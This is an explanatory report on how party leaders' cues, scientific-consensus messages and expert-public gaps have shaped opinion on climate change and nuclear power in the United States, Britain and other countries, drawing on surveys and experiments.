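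Leaders and voters could also have responded independently to the same events, most plausibly the recession after 2007. People who feared for their jobs may have worried less about the climate, and politicians may have talked about it less for the same reason. The recession could therefore explain some of the fall in national concern that seems to have been caused by politicians. But supporters of both parties experienced the recession and hot summers, and both had access to the same IPCC reports. An event could have moved them apart only if it reached them differently or they interpreted it differently. Politicians' messages met both conditions, because the two groups heard them from different leaders and trusted those leaders to different degrees.

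Donald Trump questions global warming and opposes efforts to limit it. *Elite cues and public climate attitudes* (2025), a study in the International Political Science Review, examines his influence on climate scepticism among Republicans. If Republicans simply follow their leader, they should have become more sceptical after he first took office in 2017.

Polls fit that prediction only loosely. Gallup found only a small fall in the share of Republicans who worried a great deal about global warming, but that share was already low. Grist's *Despite Trump, more Republicans grasp that climate change is our fault* reported that the share of Republicans who accepted a human cause had recovered, and linked this to their leaders talking less about the subject. If that explanation is right, Republican voters move back towards the scientists' view when their leaders stop turning them against it.

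Democrats' opinions on climate change shifted much more than Republicans' after 2016. Some Democrats may have become more worried in reaction to Trump's dismissal of the problem. But they were also hearing from Democratic leaders who considered it urgent, and the polls cannot show which had more effect.

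## Did climate change divide parties in other countries?

Climate change has divided party supporters in several other countries, including Australia and Britain, but rarely as deeply as in the United States. In many countries, people's politics are a weak predictor of whether they accept climate science. Leaders of Britain's main parties supported climate action for years, and the British public was less divided than the American public. The leaders' agreement may have limited the division but did not prevent it, and other differences between the countries could also explain the contrast.

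### Do right-wing views lead people to doubt climate science?

In spring 2016, researchers asked 5,323 people in 25 countries and territories what caused climate change and where they stood politically. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had about 160 respondents per country. They then measured how strongly right-wing views correlated with doubt about human-caused warming, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

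The correlation between right-wing political position and climate scepticism was 0.44 in the United States, 0.30 in Australia, 0.16 in Canada and 0.08 in Britain. The average for the 24 places outside the United States was also about 0.08. In India, people on the right were somewhat less sceptical than people on the left. Political position accounted for about 19% of the variation in scepticism among Americans and less than 1% among Britons (these shares are the squares of the correlations).

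The researchers also used four other measures, including whether people called themselves conservative and whether they objected to government interference. The American correlation was the highest on all five measures, and about three-quarters of the correlations across all countries were not statistically significant. Conservative values therefore do not lead people to reject climate science in every country. But samples this small can miss weak correlations. The British result, for instance, is compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.25.

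Tesler also found that the United States was the only country where greater interest in politics significantly predicted both more scepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals. This is what the cue account predicts for a country whose leaders disagree.

Outright denial was also uncommon in Europe. National Observer (2019) reported a YouGov survey in which fewer than 10% of people in most of the large European countries covered said that the climate was not changing or that humans were not responsible. The highest figure was 12%, in Poland.

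### Party divisions in Australia and Western Europe

The United States looks less exceptional when researchers compare supporters of different parties instead of people with different ideologies. *Long-Run Trends in Partisan Polarization of Climate Policy-Relevant Attitudes Across Countries*, by Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan, uses surveys from 1993, 2000, 2010 and 2020 to compare 36 countries that each took part at least twice.

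The score for each country and year measures how much of the variation in people's answers could be predicted from the party they supported. A score of 0 means that party support doesn't help predict the answer, and 1 means that it predicts the answer perfectly. In a country with two parties of equal size, the score is about 0.04 if 60% of one party's supporters and 40% of the other's consider climate change dangerous, and about 0.25 if the figures are 75% and 25%.

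Party divisions over the danger of climate change clearly grew in 14 of the 36 countries. Five were English-speaking (the United States, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and Britain) and the other nine were in Western Europe. Divisions stayed small in the remaining 22, many of them in Eastern Europe, Asia and Latin America.

Australia is the clearest case of division outside the United States. These two countries and New Zealand had the steepest increases in division and reached the highest scores. In all three, party support came to predict concern about climate change better than it predicted views on private enterprise and income inequality, which have traditionally divided left from right. Supporters of mainstream parties account for much of the division in both Australia and the United States.

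In Western Europe, by contrast, the division was larger when researchers asked whether people would accept higher prices, higher taxes or a lower standard of living to protect the environment. On these questions, party divisions grew faster in Finland than in the United States. Supporters of green and right-wing populist parties accounted for much of the division in Western Europe, while supporters of mainstream parties differed less. Voters in a Western European country could therefore become divided even when its largest parties broadly agreed.

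These results are compatible with the weak correlations from 2016 because party and ideology differ. Free-market views explain little of the growth in party divisions, except in a few countries such as the United States. Caldwell and colleagues also found that supporters of different parties were generally moving in different directions, rather than all becoming more concerned at different speeds, which the learning account does not predict. However, some of the movement may have come from people choosing a party that already shared their views on climate.

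### The British consensus and its end

Conservative leaders in Britain endorsed climate science early and supported climate laws for years before turning against them. Conservative prime minister Margaret Thatcher backed scientists' warnings in 1988. In 2008, Gordon Brown's Labour government introduced the Climate Change Act, which set legal limits on the country's emissions. According to Oxford University's Smith School, the Conservative opposition supported the bill enthusiastically and proposed amendments to strengthen it. The party's leader, David Cameron, saw green policies as a way to modernise it. Briefly's *Kemi Badenoch vows to repeal Climate Change Act*, a summary of a Guardian article, describes Conservative support as almost unanimous.

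In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government strengthened the law to require net zero emissions by 2050. Under net zero, a country cuts its emissions heavily and removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. The main opposition parties backed the target.

The consensus began to break in September 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government delayed some climate measures. It objected to the cost but said it still wanted to tackle climate change. His successor as party leader, Kemi Badenoch, went further and disowned the 2050 target on 18 March 2025, saying it would be impossible to meet without bankrupting the country (Evans, 2025, *Factcheck*). On 2 October she promised to scrap the entire 2008 law, according to the Guardian's *Kemi Badenoch vows to repeal Climate Change Act* (2025).

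By then the Conservatives faced a rival on the right, Reform UK, which opposes net zero outright. More in Common's *Local and Devolved Elections Climate Report* (2026) notes that Reform had led national polls for well over a year.

### Did British voters move before their leaders?

Fisher (2026), in *Net Zero by 2050 law loses majority support*, compares eight polls that asked the same question about the 2050 law.

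| Poll | Approve | Strongly approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 60% | 28% | 8% |
| March 2020 | 65% | 27% | 7% |
| November 2021 | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| April 2022 | 56% | 24% | 8% |
| July 2023 | 59% | 22% | 11% |
| June 2024 | 54% | 19% | 11% |
| March 2025 | 52% | 19% | 18% |
| August 2026 | 46% | 15% | 19% |

Strong approval of the law had already fallen by six points before Sunak changed course, which is too much to be chance, so enthusiasm was fading while the main parties still supported the law. The "approve" column hides this decline because it also includes people who approved less strongly. Total approval was almost the same in July 2023 as in 2019 and fell after Sunak changed course, so on its own it would suggest that the public followed its leaders.

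Support for some specific policies also fell early. King's College London found that support for subsidising electric cars, even if it might mean higher fuel duty, dropped from 51% in 2021 to 39% in 2024 and 34% in 2025. Most of that fall came before Badenoch openly opposed the target, and some may have come before Sunak changed policy.

Disapproval of the 2050 law rose most between June 2024 and March 2025. The March poll began three days after Badenoch's speech, but the previous poll was nine months earlier, so her speech may have contributed little to the rise.

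These figures cover the whole public, and the evidence on Conservative voters is patchier. BusinessGreen's *Survey* reported that over half of them still supported the target in spring 2025, after Badenoch had dropped it. The Independent's *Most Tory voters oppose major Kemi Badenoch policy* reported that 51% of party members supported the target after she promised to repeal the Act. In November 2025 YouGov found 48% of Conservative voters in favour and 37% against. The polls covered different groups, so they cannot show whether Conservative support fell over the year, but in each one about half of those surveyed still supported the target after Badenoch had rejected it.

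Conservative voters may not have changed their views because senior Conservatives disagreed about the repeal plan. Theresa May called it "retrograde", and Alok Sharma warned that it would put investment and jobs at risk. Voters may also need more time to follow a new leader, particularly when the leader opposes a policy their party had defended for years.

YouGov's *Only one in three believe that climate change is a result of human activity* reports that a substantial group of voters on the Conservative right had moved to Reform by the 2024 election. They included some of the most sceptical Conservatives, so their departure would have raised the share of Conservative voters who support net zero. This could hide a fall in support among those who stayed.

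This makes it harder to tell whether politicians were leading voters or following them. Badenoch disagreed with many of her remaining voters, but she may have been trying to win back those who had left. In YouGov's November poll, 67% of Reform voters opposed net zero. Caldwell and colleagues point out that mainstream parties often move closer to green or populist parties to attract their supporters.

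But few voters seem to have switched to Reform because of climate policy. IPPR's *Revealed*, a summary of research by a think tank that favours climate action, reports that only 4% of people who switched from Labour to Reform gave climate or net zero as a reason. It concludes that people whose attitudes changed had more often switched party than been persuaded about net zero itself. LabourList's *The public support net zero; Labour should too* (2026), an opinion article drawing on the same research, argues that people become more hostile to net zero once they support Reform. That would be a clear case of voters adopting their new party's position, although people do not always know or admit why they switched.

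IPPR also says that politicians' rhetoric has become more negative since 2022 while voters' attitudes have changed little. Fisher's figures suggest that voters have shifted more than that. Before IPPR published its findings in March 2026, approval of the law had already fallen by eight points since 2019, and disapproval had more than doubled. But the argument in Britain is mainly about policy, and Fisher notes that the public still believes in climate science.

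### Most people want action, but few realise it

Large majorities can support climate action even where parties disagree about it. In 2021 and 2022, Gallup interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries with 92% of the world's population. Of those interviewed, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, 86% said people in their country should try to fight it, and 89% wanted their government to do more.

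Respondents did not have to pay anything when they said yes, and the question about governments did not mention taxes or fuel prices. But stated willingness was related to actual giving in a separate American study, where people who said they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more to a climate charity than other people did. The share of people willing to give 1% was lower in rich countries, at 62% in the richest fifth of countries compared with 78% in the poorest fifth.

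The interviewers also asked people to guess what percentage of others in their country would give 1%. The average guess was 43%, which was 26 points too low. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries, although in one the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

This misperception could hold back climate action, because people who thought others would contribute were more willing to contribute themselves. For each percentage point higher that people guessed the share of others who would contribute to be, they were 0.46 percentage points more likely to contribute. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting a 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points. But people may instead assume that others think as they do, in which case correcting their guesses would change much less.

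Politicians make the same mistake. According to IPPR, Conservative MPs underestimate public support for net zero by about 18 points. The Tyndall Centre's *Public seminar on politician and public support for decarbonisation* (2026) describes a regular British survey in which MPs and the public both consistently underestimate this support. An MP who thinks voters oppose a policy may abandon it without pressure from them. News coverage may encourage the error. Carbon Brief counted nearly 100 British newspaper editorials against climate action in 2025, more than twice as many as supported it.

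### How much can agreement between parties explain?

In 2016, the main British parties supported climate action, while many leading Republicans in the United States did not. Right-wing views were closely linked to climate scepticism only in the United States. This contrast fits the idea that agreement between party leaders limits division among voters.

But British voters grew more divided by party even while party leaders agreed. Caldwell and colleagues found widening party divisions over the danger of climate change, using surveys from no later than 2020, before Sunak and Badenoch broke with the consensus. Agreement among party leaders may keep such divisions smaller, but the British evidence does not show that it can prevent them or keep voters enthusiastic.

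Fossil-fuel interests are another possible explanation. In the 25-country study, right-wing views and scepticism were more strongly correlated in countries with higher emissions per person. The United States, Australia and Canada all have large fossil-fuel industries, which have reason to oppose climate policy and can lobby politicians. People in those countries may also expect to give up more under climate policy. Emissions could therefore explain the disagreement among both leaders and voters.

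Party systems also affect whether climate change divides the main parties. In much of Western Europe, voters who dislike climate policy can support a populist party while the mainstream parties continue to agree. American voters have only two major parties, so the same disagreement is more likely to divide them.

Comparing Britain before and after 2023 avoids some of these problems, because its economy changed much less than its leaders' positions did. But Reform's rise changed the party system at the same time, and energy bills and the cost of living had become more pressing. British leaders may also have found it easier to agree in 2008 because their voters' views were already fairly close.

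## Does telling people that scientists agree change their minds?

Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming changes what they think scientists believe. It has a much smaller effect on what they believe themselves, and very little effect on whether they want more done about warming. Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which people read one sentence and answer questions minutes later.

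### The gateway belief model

In 2014 only 12% of Americans put agreement among climate scientists at 90% or more. van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, argued that correcting this mistake could change other opinions too. Their gateway belief model has three steps:

1. Someone reads a consensus message and raises their estimate of the share of climate scientists who agree.
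2. The higher estimate makes them surer that the planet is warming and that humans are the cause. It also makes them more worried, partly because they are now surer of the facts.
3. Because they believe and worry more, they want more action.

The model assumes that people use agreement among experts as a shortcut, because many experts together are less likely to be wrong than one. Conservatives can also accept that scientists agree without giving up their political identity, which may make this belief easier to change than other beliefs about the climate.

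The researchers tested the model by asking 1,104 Americans for their views before and after most of them read a consensus message. The message was plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor. On average, it raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points compared with a control group.

The researchers then estimated how strongly a change in each opinion predicted a change in the next. All the opinions used scales from 0 to 100, so multiplying the estimates gives the effect at each step:

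- **Belief that the climate is changing:** 12.8 × 0.12 = 1.54 points.
- **Belief that humans are the cause:** 12.8 × 0.15 = 1.92 points.
- **Worry:** (12.8 × 0.07) + (1.54 × 0.07) + (1.92 × 0.13) = 1.25 points.
- **Support for action:** (1.54 × 0.08) + (1.92 × 0.08) + (1.25 × 0.19) = 0.51 points.

A rise of almost 13 points in perceived consensus therefore led to about half a point of extra support.

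Only the first step in the chain is experimental, because the researchers randomly assigned the message but not the later beliefs. People who became more worried also became more supportive, but something else could have caused both changes.

### How much of the effect survives?

The original control group was much smaller than the group that read a message, so van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach repeated the test in *The gateway belief model* (2019) with 6,301 American adults in two nearly equal groups. To hide the survey's purpose, they also asked about drunk driving, the Apple Watch and a new Star Wars film. One group read that "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening", while the other sorted words. Both groups answered the same questions before and after.

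| Question | Change with message | Change in control group | Difference | Difference as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of climate scientists who agree (0–100) | +16.81 | +0.62 | 16.19 | 16.2% |
| Humans are the cause (1–7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.20 | 3.3% |
| Global warming is happening (1–7) | +0.21 | +0.08 | 0.13 | 2.2% |
| Worry (1–7) | +0.28 | +0.18 | 0.10 | 1.7% |
| People should do more (1–7) | +0.11 | +0.03 | 0.08 | 1.3% |

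The effect on support was about a twelfth of the effect on perceived consensus, after allowing for the different scales. Worry rose by 0.18 points in the control group, who had only sorted words, perhaps because answering questions about global warming made them think about it. Without a control group, the message would have seemed to raise worry almost three times as much as it did.

The last question in the table is also a weak measure of support for policy. It was whether people should be doing more or less to reduce climate change, with no mention of a tax, a law or a cost. The average answer was already 5.46 out of 7. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that future studies should measure support for specific policies.

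They argue that small effects can still matter across a whole population. Psychologists often compare effects on different scales using Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups' average answers by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The researchers calculate that a *d* of 0.15 is roughly equivalent to support rising from 50% to 54%, enough to decide a close vote. But they measured an effect on support of only 0.09, which by the same method is a rise of a little over two points. Even that could matter in a close referendum, if it lasted until polling day and applied to the policy on the ballot.

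### Results from other countries and topics

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested the same 97% message in a study of 10,527 participants across six continents. About a third read this message and another third read a control text. The table compares their results with the American replication.

| Effect of the 97% message (Cohen's *d*) | United States, 2019 | 27 countries, 2024 |
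|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Humans are the cause | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The effects shrink in the same order in both studies, but they are at most about half as large in the 27-country study. The estimate for support is so close to zero that the message may have had no effect on it.

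The participants in the 27 countries had less to learn, because before reading anything they estimated on average that about 85% of climate scientists agreed, compared with 67% in the American study. They were also not representative of their countries, because the researchers recruited whoever they could reach online. The national samples ranged from nine people in Lebanon to 634 in Germany, and more than two-thirds of all participants had a university degree. Less educated participants might have changed their views more.

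The remaining third of participants also read that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. The researchers expected this to increase worry and support further, because it concerned how serious the problem was, but it did not. People already had a fairly accurate idea of how many scientists saw a crisis, so they learned little from the extra sentence. The researchers also suggest that 88% may not have seemed like enough agreement to convince people.

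A meta-analysis by van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022), *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, found similar results. It combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. The average effect was 0.55 on perceived consensus and 0.12 on belief in the scientific facts, using a measure very similar to Cohen's *d*. The results for climate change and modified food were very similar, but there were too few vaccination experiments to draw a conclusion about vaccination. Većkalov and colleagues cite another meta-analysis that found no effect on support for public action, although it also covered other kinds of climate message.

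Most of these experiments took place in the United States, but *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), a large replication in China, also supports the model. Participants who said that global warming had affected them less were more likely to raise their estimate of scientific agreement, which again suggests that the message works best on people who do not already take the problem seriously.

### Do people just repeat the number?

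Someone who has just read "97%" may type "97" a few minutes later without believing it, either from memory or to please the researchers. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* tests this possibility by assuming that everyone who answered 97% or close to it was merely repeating the figure. Even on that assumption, estimates were more accurate among people who had read the message than in the control group. People who answered exactly 97% also changed their own beliefs slightly more than people who gave another number, whereas we would expect them to change less if they were only remembering the figure. This second result is less convincing, since people eager to please may adjust all their answers.

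The survey's opening questions could also influence the results. Some researchers have found that a consensus message changes people's views of climate change when the survey has already asked for those views, but has no significant effect otherwise. Asking twice lets researchers detect smaller changes, but it may also prompt people to adjust their answers to match what they have just read. Outside a survey, people rarely state their opinion just before hearing that scientists agree.

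*Learning from and about scientists*, a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, found that people who learned of the consensus also came to see climate scientists as more credible, especially more skilled. This increase in credibility could account for up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief in climate change.

### Kahan's objection

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School argues that people decide who counts as an expert partly by whether the expert's conclusion suits their own group. Two people can then follow the same debate and come away with different ideas of what most experts think, so he does not see a shortage of information as the main problem.

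The main evidence comes from *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman. According to The Journalist's Resource, they surveyed 1,500 American adults about climate change, nuclear waste disposal and carrying concealed handguns. In one part of the survey, they asked whether most experts agreed with various claims, disagreed with them or were divided.

In the experiment, participants imagined that a friend wanted to know whether the author of a book on one of these subjects was a trustworthy expert. In the climate example described in *Why 'scientific consensus' fails to persuade* (2010), the book's author had a PhD in a relevant field from a major university, taught at another, and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants read that he considered the risk high, and others that he considered it low. Whether they called him an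 expert depended largely on whether his conclusion matched the view held by people who shared their values.

This could distort someone's idea of the consensus. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a man sees 20 climate scientists in the news over several years, and that 18 warn about warming and two doubt it. If he accepts both doubters as experts but only three of the other 18, he will think that experts are divided three to two, even though he heard an accurate sample of scientific opinion.

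In most experiments, consensus messages have not pushed the two sides further apart, although Kahan's argument suggests they might. In the 2019 replication, conservatives started with a lower average estimate of scientific agreement than liberals (62% compared with 76%), and then raised their estimates more. In the 27-country study, people with little trust in climate scientists also corrected their estimates more than people who trusted them. Both groups probably changed more because their initial estimates were less accurate. Only a few experiments have found a backlash.

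However, conservatives in the American replication learned more about what scientists thought but did not change their own beliefs about climate change noticeably more than liberals did. The message therefore did little to close the gap between the two groups' views.

Some people also resent a message that seems to tell them what to think. Ma and colleagues (2019) found that this reaction could indirectly lower support for climate policy, but Rode (2022) points out that they did not report the message's total effect. The message could still have raised support on average, even if some people resented it.

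Kahan also disputed the statistics in the 2015 study, arguing that the message had not significantly changed people's beliefs about climate change or their support for action. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the message had directly changed key beliefs, and that they had only ever predicted an indirect effect on support. Their larger replication then found a small overall effect on support as well. So the message does have some effect in surveys, although the 27-country study could not confirm the effect on support.

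Both sides may be right, because they tested different things. Kahan's participants judged one scientist at a time and could dismiss any whose conclusion they disliked. A consensus message tells people how many scientists agree, so they have no individual scientist to reject. But people usually hear from scientists in the news one at a time, as they did in Kahan's experiment.

Kahan also questions whether laboratory results hold outside the lab, where people hear competing messages. He argued that scientists and campaigners had publicised the climate consensus for years without much change in public opinion. The model's defenders replied in 2019 that misinformation had cancelled out much of the effect, and that since 2010 more Americans had recognised the consensus and the parties had moved closer together. Their claim about these trends has held up poorly, because perceived consensus has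 not risen since 2023 and the parties remain far apart on whether humans are causing climate change.

### From one message to decades of news

The effect of a single message fades quickly. *Communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports that 40% of the original effect on perceived consensus remained after 26 days. If the original gain was 16 points, as in the 2019 replication, between six and seven points would be left. The effect was most persistent among people who doubted or dismissed climate change. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to reach sceptics, but a month is short compared with the decades over which the parties moved apart.

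Competing messages can also undo the effect. In a longer experiment with four rounds of surveys, people who read news about climate science became better informed, but most of the gain disappeared in later rounds. Opinion articles that questioned the science reversed the gain, while stories about party conflict had no measurable effect. In *The gateway (mis)belief model*, Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025) reanalysed two online studies with 207 and 755 American participants and found that misinformation lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement. Lower estimates in turn predicted lower support for action.

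Repeating the message might make its effect last, but there is a limit to how much it could raise support through perceived consensus alone. The average participant in the 2015 study initially estimated the consensus at 67%, so a perfect campaign could raise that estimate by 30 points. At the rate in that study, this would add about 1.2 points of support on a 100-point scale. The 2019 results imply about 2.5. These calculations assume that a belief held for years has no more influence than one acquired a few minutes ago, which may be wrong. Even so, to explain much of the divide between the parties, ignorance of the consensus would need to have a far larger effect than these experiments found.

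Researchers have rarely tested consensus messages outside surveys. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) describes short doorstep conversations with 158 Americans. If half of them heard the message, a simple comparison of the two groups could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. That is nearly four times the average effect on belief that van Stekelenburg and colleagues found, which was 0.12.

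Better evidence comes from vaccination, where a consensus message has changed what people did. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* cites a large Czech study in which more people got a COVID-19 vaccine after learning how widely doctors trusted it. Getting vaccinated is a single step people can take themselves, like switching from a spray can to a roll-on deodorant. Someone who becomes convinced about climate change has no equally simple way to act on it, and may still dislike the proposed policies.

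Survey experiments also leave out how politicians and campaigners respond. In 2002 the Republican strategist Frank Luntz warned that people's views on global warming would change if they came to believe scientists had settled the question, so he advised his side to keep scientific uncertainty at the centre of the debate. A consensus message that worked well in a survey could provoke this kind of response in public debate, and people would then hear both the message and the response.

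## What happens when experts are less worried than the public?

Scientists warned the public about ozone depletion and climate change, but most have been less worried than the public about nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food, and their reassurance has often failed to convince people. The evidence is mixed on whether people accept warnings from experts more readily than reassurance. Since 2020, Americans have moved towards scientists' view of nuclear power, while their beliefs about the cause of climate change have barely changed.

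### How far apart are scientists and the public?

Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (2015) compares the views of American adults with those of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large general scientific society. Pew surveyed 2,002 adults and 3,748 AAAS members between August and October 2014 (*Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues*, 2015). The table shows seven questions about risk.

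| Position most scientists took | Scientists | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scientists calmer than the public** | | | |
| GM food is generally safe to eat | 88% | 37% | 51 |
| Food grown with pesticides is generally safe to eat | 68% | 28% | 40 |
| The US should build more nuclear plants | 65% | 45% | 20 |
| **Scientists more worried than the public** | | | |
| Climate change is mostly due to human activity | 87% | 50% | 37 |
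| World population growth will be a major problem | 82% | 59% | 23 |
| The US should not allow more offshore drilling | 66% | 44% | 22 |
| The US should not increase fracking for oil and gas | 66% | 51% | 15 |

The gap between scientists and the public averages 37 points on questions where scientists were less worried and 24 points where they were more worried. This gives some support to the idea that people find reassurance harder to accept than warnings, but seven questions are too few to establish it. There is also a counterexample: the gap on climate change, where scientists were more worried, is nearly twice as large as the gap on nuclear power, where they were less worried. AAAS members come from every field, so most of those who judged GM food were not specialists in it. A third of the members opposed building more nuclear plants, so they were far from a consensus on that question.

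Pew has since asked the public again about nuclear power and climate change. In 2025, 59% supported building more nuclear plants, and in 2026, 48% blamed climate change mostly on human activity. If scientists' views have not changed, the gap between them and the public has shrunk from 20 points to six on nuclear power and grown slightly on climate change. Pew changed its survey methods in between, but nearly all of the rise in support for nuclear power came after 2020, when the change was complete.

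### Why people fear reactors more than X-rays

Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, has spent decades studying why the public and experts rank dangers differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Power Coverage Focused Morbidly on Risk* (1994) reports that in one of his best-known studies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, ahead of smoking, guns and driving. Experts ranked it 20th, below swimming and bicycling.

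In Slovic's account, experts judge a hazard mainly by how many people it is likely to kill. Other people also care about what kind of hazard it is:

- **Dread.** People fear a hazard more if it could cause a catastrophe that kills many at once.
- **Unfamiliarity.** They fear it more if it is new or poorly understood, or if the harm appears only years later.
- **Lack of control.** They fear it more if they did not choose to take the risk and cannot do much to avoid it.

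Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of the scale on all these qualities. Driving kills far more people, but drivers choose to do it and feel in control.

The public's fear of radiation depends on its source. Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, says the public rates medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas, as much less risky than nuclear power. Most radiation experts consider X-rays and radon more dangerous than the public does. Expert warnings can therefore also fail to persuade the public if the hazard is familiar or natural.

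Slovic also argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993), he attributes conflicts over risk to a loss of trust rather than to public ignorance or irrationality. If he is right, experts who offer reassurance are at a disadvantage, because a single accident can discredit their promise that reactors are safe, while those who warn of danger can remain credible after a year without one.

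The first evidence for this asymmetry came from college students, who said that bad news about nuclear power would change their trust much more than good news would. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about GM food. But many Britons already disliked GM food, and people who dislike something may take bad news about it more seriously. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which the effect of news on trust depended on people's initial trust in the nuclear industry or the food supply, as well as on the type of news. Bad news may therefore do less damage to an industry that people already trust.

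### Scientists stayed calm while the public turned against nuclear power

In 1971, 58% of Americans said they would accept a nuclear plant in their community. By 1980 only 28% would, and 63% were opposed. The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody but frightened many people. It cannot explain the whole fall, because opinion had started to turn against nuclear power earlier in the 1970s.

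Scientists did not turn against nuclear power as the public did. In a 1980 survey of 741 scientists, 89% wanted to proceed with nuclear energy and 9% did not, according to Reason's *Nuclear News Meltdown* (2011). In another survey in 1987, a year after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, scientists who considered American reactors safe still outnumbered those who considered them unsafe by four to one, almost the same ratio as in 1980. *The Scientific Consensus on Nuclear Power Plant Safety One Year After Chernobyl* (Bisconti, 2021) reports that the 1987 researchers also asked scientists which of five industrial facilities they would prefer to live near, and that more chose the nuclear plant than any other.

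Most of the influential people in the field agreed with the scientists. In October 1980 Cohen and Lichter sent a questionnaire to the people with the most influence over American nuclear policy, and 274 replied (*Nuclear Power*). About four in five of those in Congress and in regulatory agencies outside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission favoured nuclear development, as did 95% of outside experts. All 12 leaders of environmental and anti-nuclear groups wanted to halt it. Only 27% of the congressional group replied, so its figure is uncertain.

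The cue account can still explain why the public turned against nuclear power while most leaders supported it. Leaders expressed that support privately, so people could not take cues from it. In public, Congress and regulators were holding more hearings on nuclear power, and the hearings had become more critical.

### Did the news misrepresent the experts?

The political scientists Rothman and Lichter (1987) argued in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* that Americans misjudged what scientists thought about nuclear power, partly because of news coverage. Research by Lichter's media centre found that between 69% and 82% of engineers, energy scientists and nuclear specialists favoured rapid nuclear development, compared with 24% of science journalists.

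Lichter and Rothman also examined major news coverage from 1970 to 1983. In *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?*, an article in The Christian Science Monitor, they reported that critics of nuclear power outnumbered supporters by five to one among the experts cited on television. A viewer who assumed that these experts were typical would have thought that most experts opposed nuclear power. In Lichter and Rothman's own poll, however, experts endorsed the safety of American plants by about six to one.

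If this is right, many Americans who feared nuclear power may have been following what they thought was expert opinion, rather than rejecting it. Coverage was already negative before Three Mile Island, which fits the decline in support earlier in the 1970s. But a count of who appeared in the news does not show that the coverage changed anyone's mind.

Rothman and Lichter blamed journalists' political views for the slant. Plutzer (1998), in *Ideology and Elites Perceptions of the Safety of New Technologies*, tested this with a telephone survey of scientists, journalists and federal policymakers. Ideology influenced how all three groups judged safety, and profession made only a small difference, so journalists were not unusual in letting politics affect their judgement. Some of the slant also has a simpler explanation. Lichter and Rothman themselves reported that anti-nuclear scientists were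 more willing than others to speak publicly, so journalists would have found them more easily.

### What brought support back?

Gallup has asked Americans since 1994 whether they favour using nuclear energy for electricity. In 1994, only eight years after Chernobyl, 57% did. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that support reached 62% in 2010, fell below half in 2016, and recovered to 55% in 2023 and 61% in 2025.

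Accidents explain these changes poorly. The meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant, caused by a tsunami in March 2011, may have reduced Americans' enthusiasm for nuclear energy, but they did not reverse American opinion. Supporters still outnumbered opponents until 2015, and more than half of Democrats, who are usually less favourable, supported nuclear energy in 2012. Most Americans opposed it only in 2016, five years after the accident.

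Energy prices explain some of the pattern. Gallup notes that petrol was cheap in 2016, so people had less reason to want other energy sources, and suggests that inflation since 2021 may have raised support for nuclear energy. But the share of Americans who worried a great deal about the availability and cost of energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, while support for nuclear energy rose. High prices may have started the recovery in support, but growing worry about energy cannot explain why it continued.

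Cues from party leaders fit the recent rise better. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that the Trump administration and members of both parties in Congress support expanding nuclear power. Between 2020 and 2025, support for more plants rose by 16 points among Republicans, to 69%, and by 15 points among Democrats, to 52%. Zaller's model predicts this parallel movement when leaders agree. However, politicians may have become more supportive because voters already were. A major law preserving tax incentives for nuclear power did not pass until July 2025, two months after Pew's interviews.

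Concern about climate change may also have helped. When Pew asked supporters of nuclear power for their main reason, 40% said it was clean or low in carbon, and only 13% said it was safe. Among opponents, 44% cited safety concerns. Many supporters may therefore have changed their view of the benefits without becoming much less afraid of an accident.

Better knowledge is a less likely explanation for the rise in support. Bisconti Research (2026), which specialises in polls about nuclear energy, found that Americans felt less well informed about it than a year earlier but supported it more. People's sense of how much they know is a rough measure of their knowledge, but if learning had raised support, we would expect them to feel better informed.

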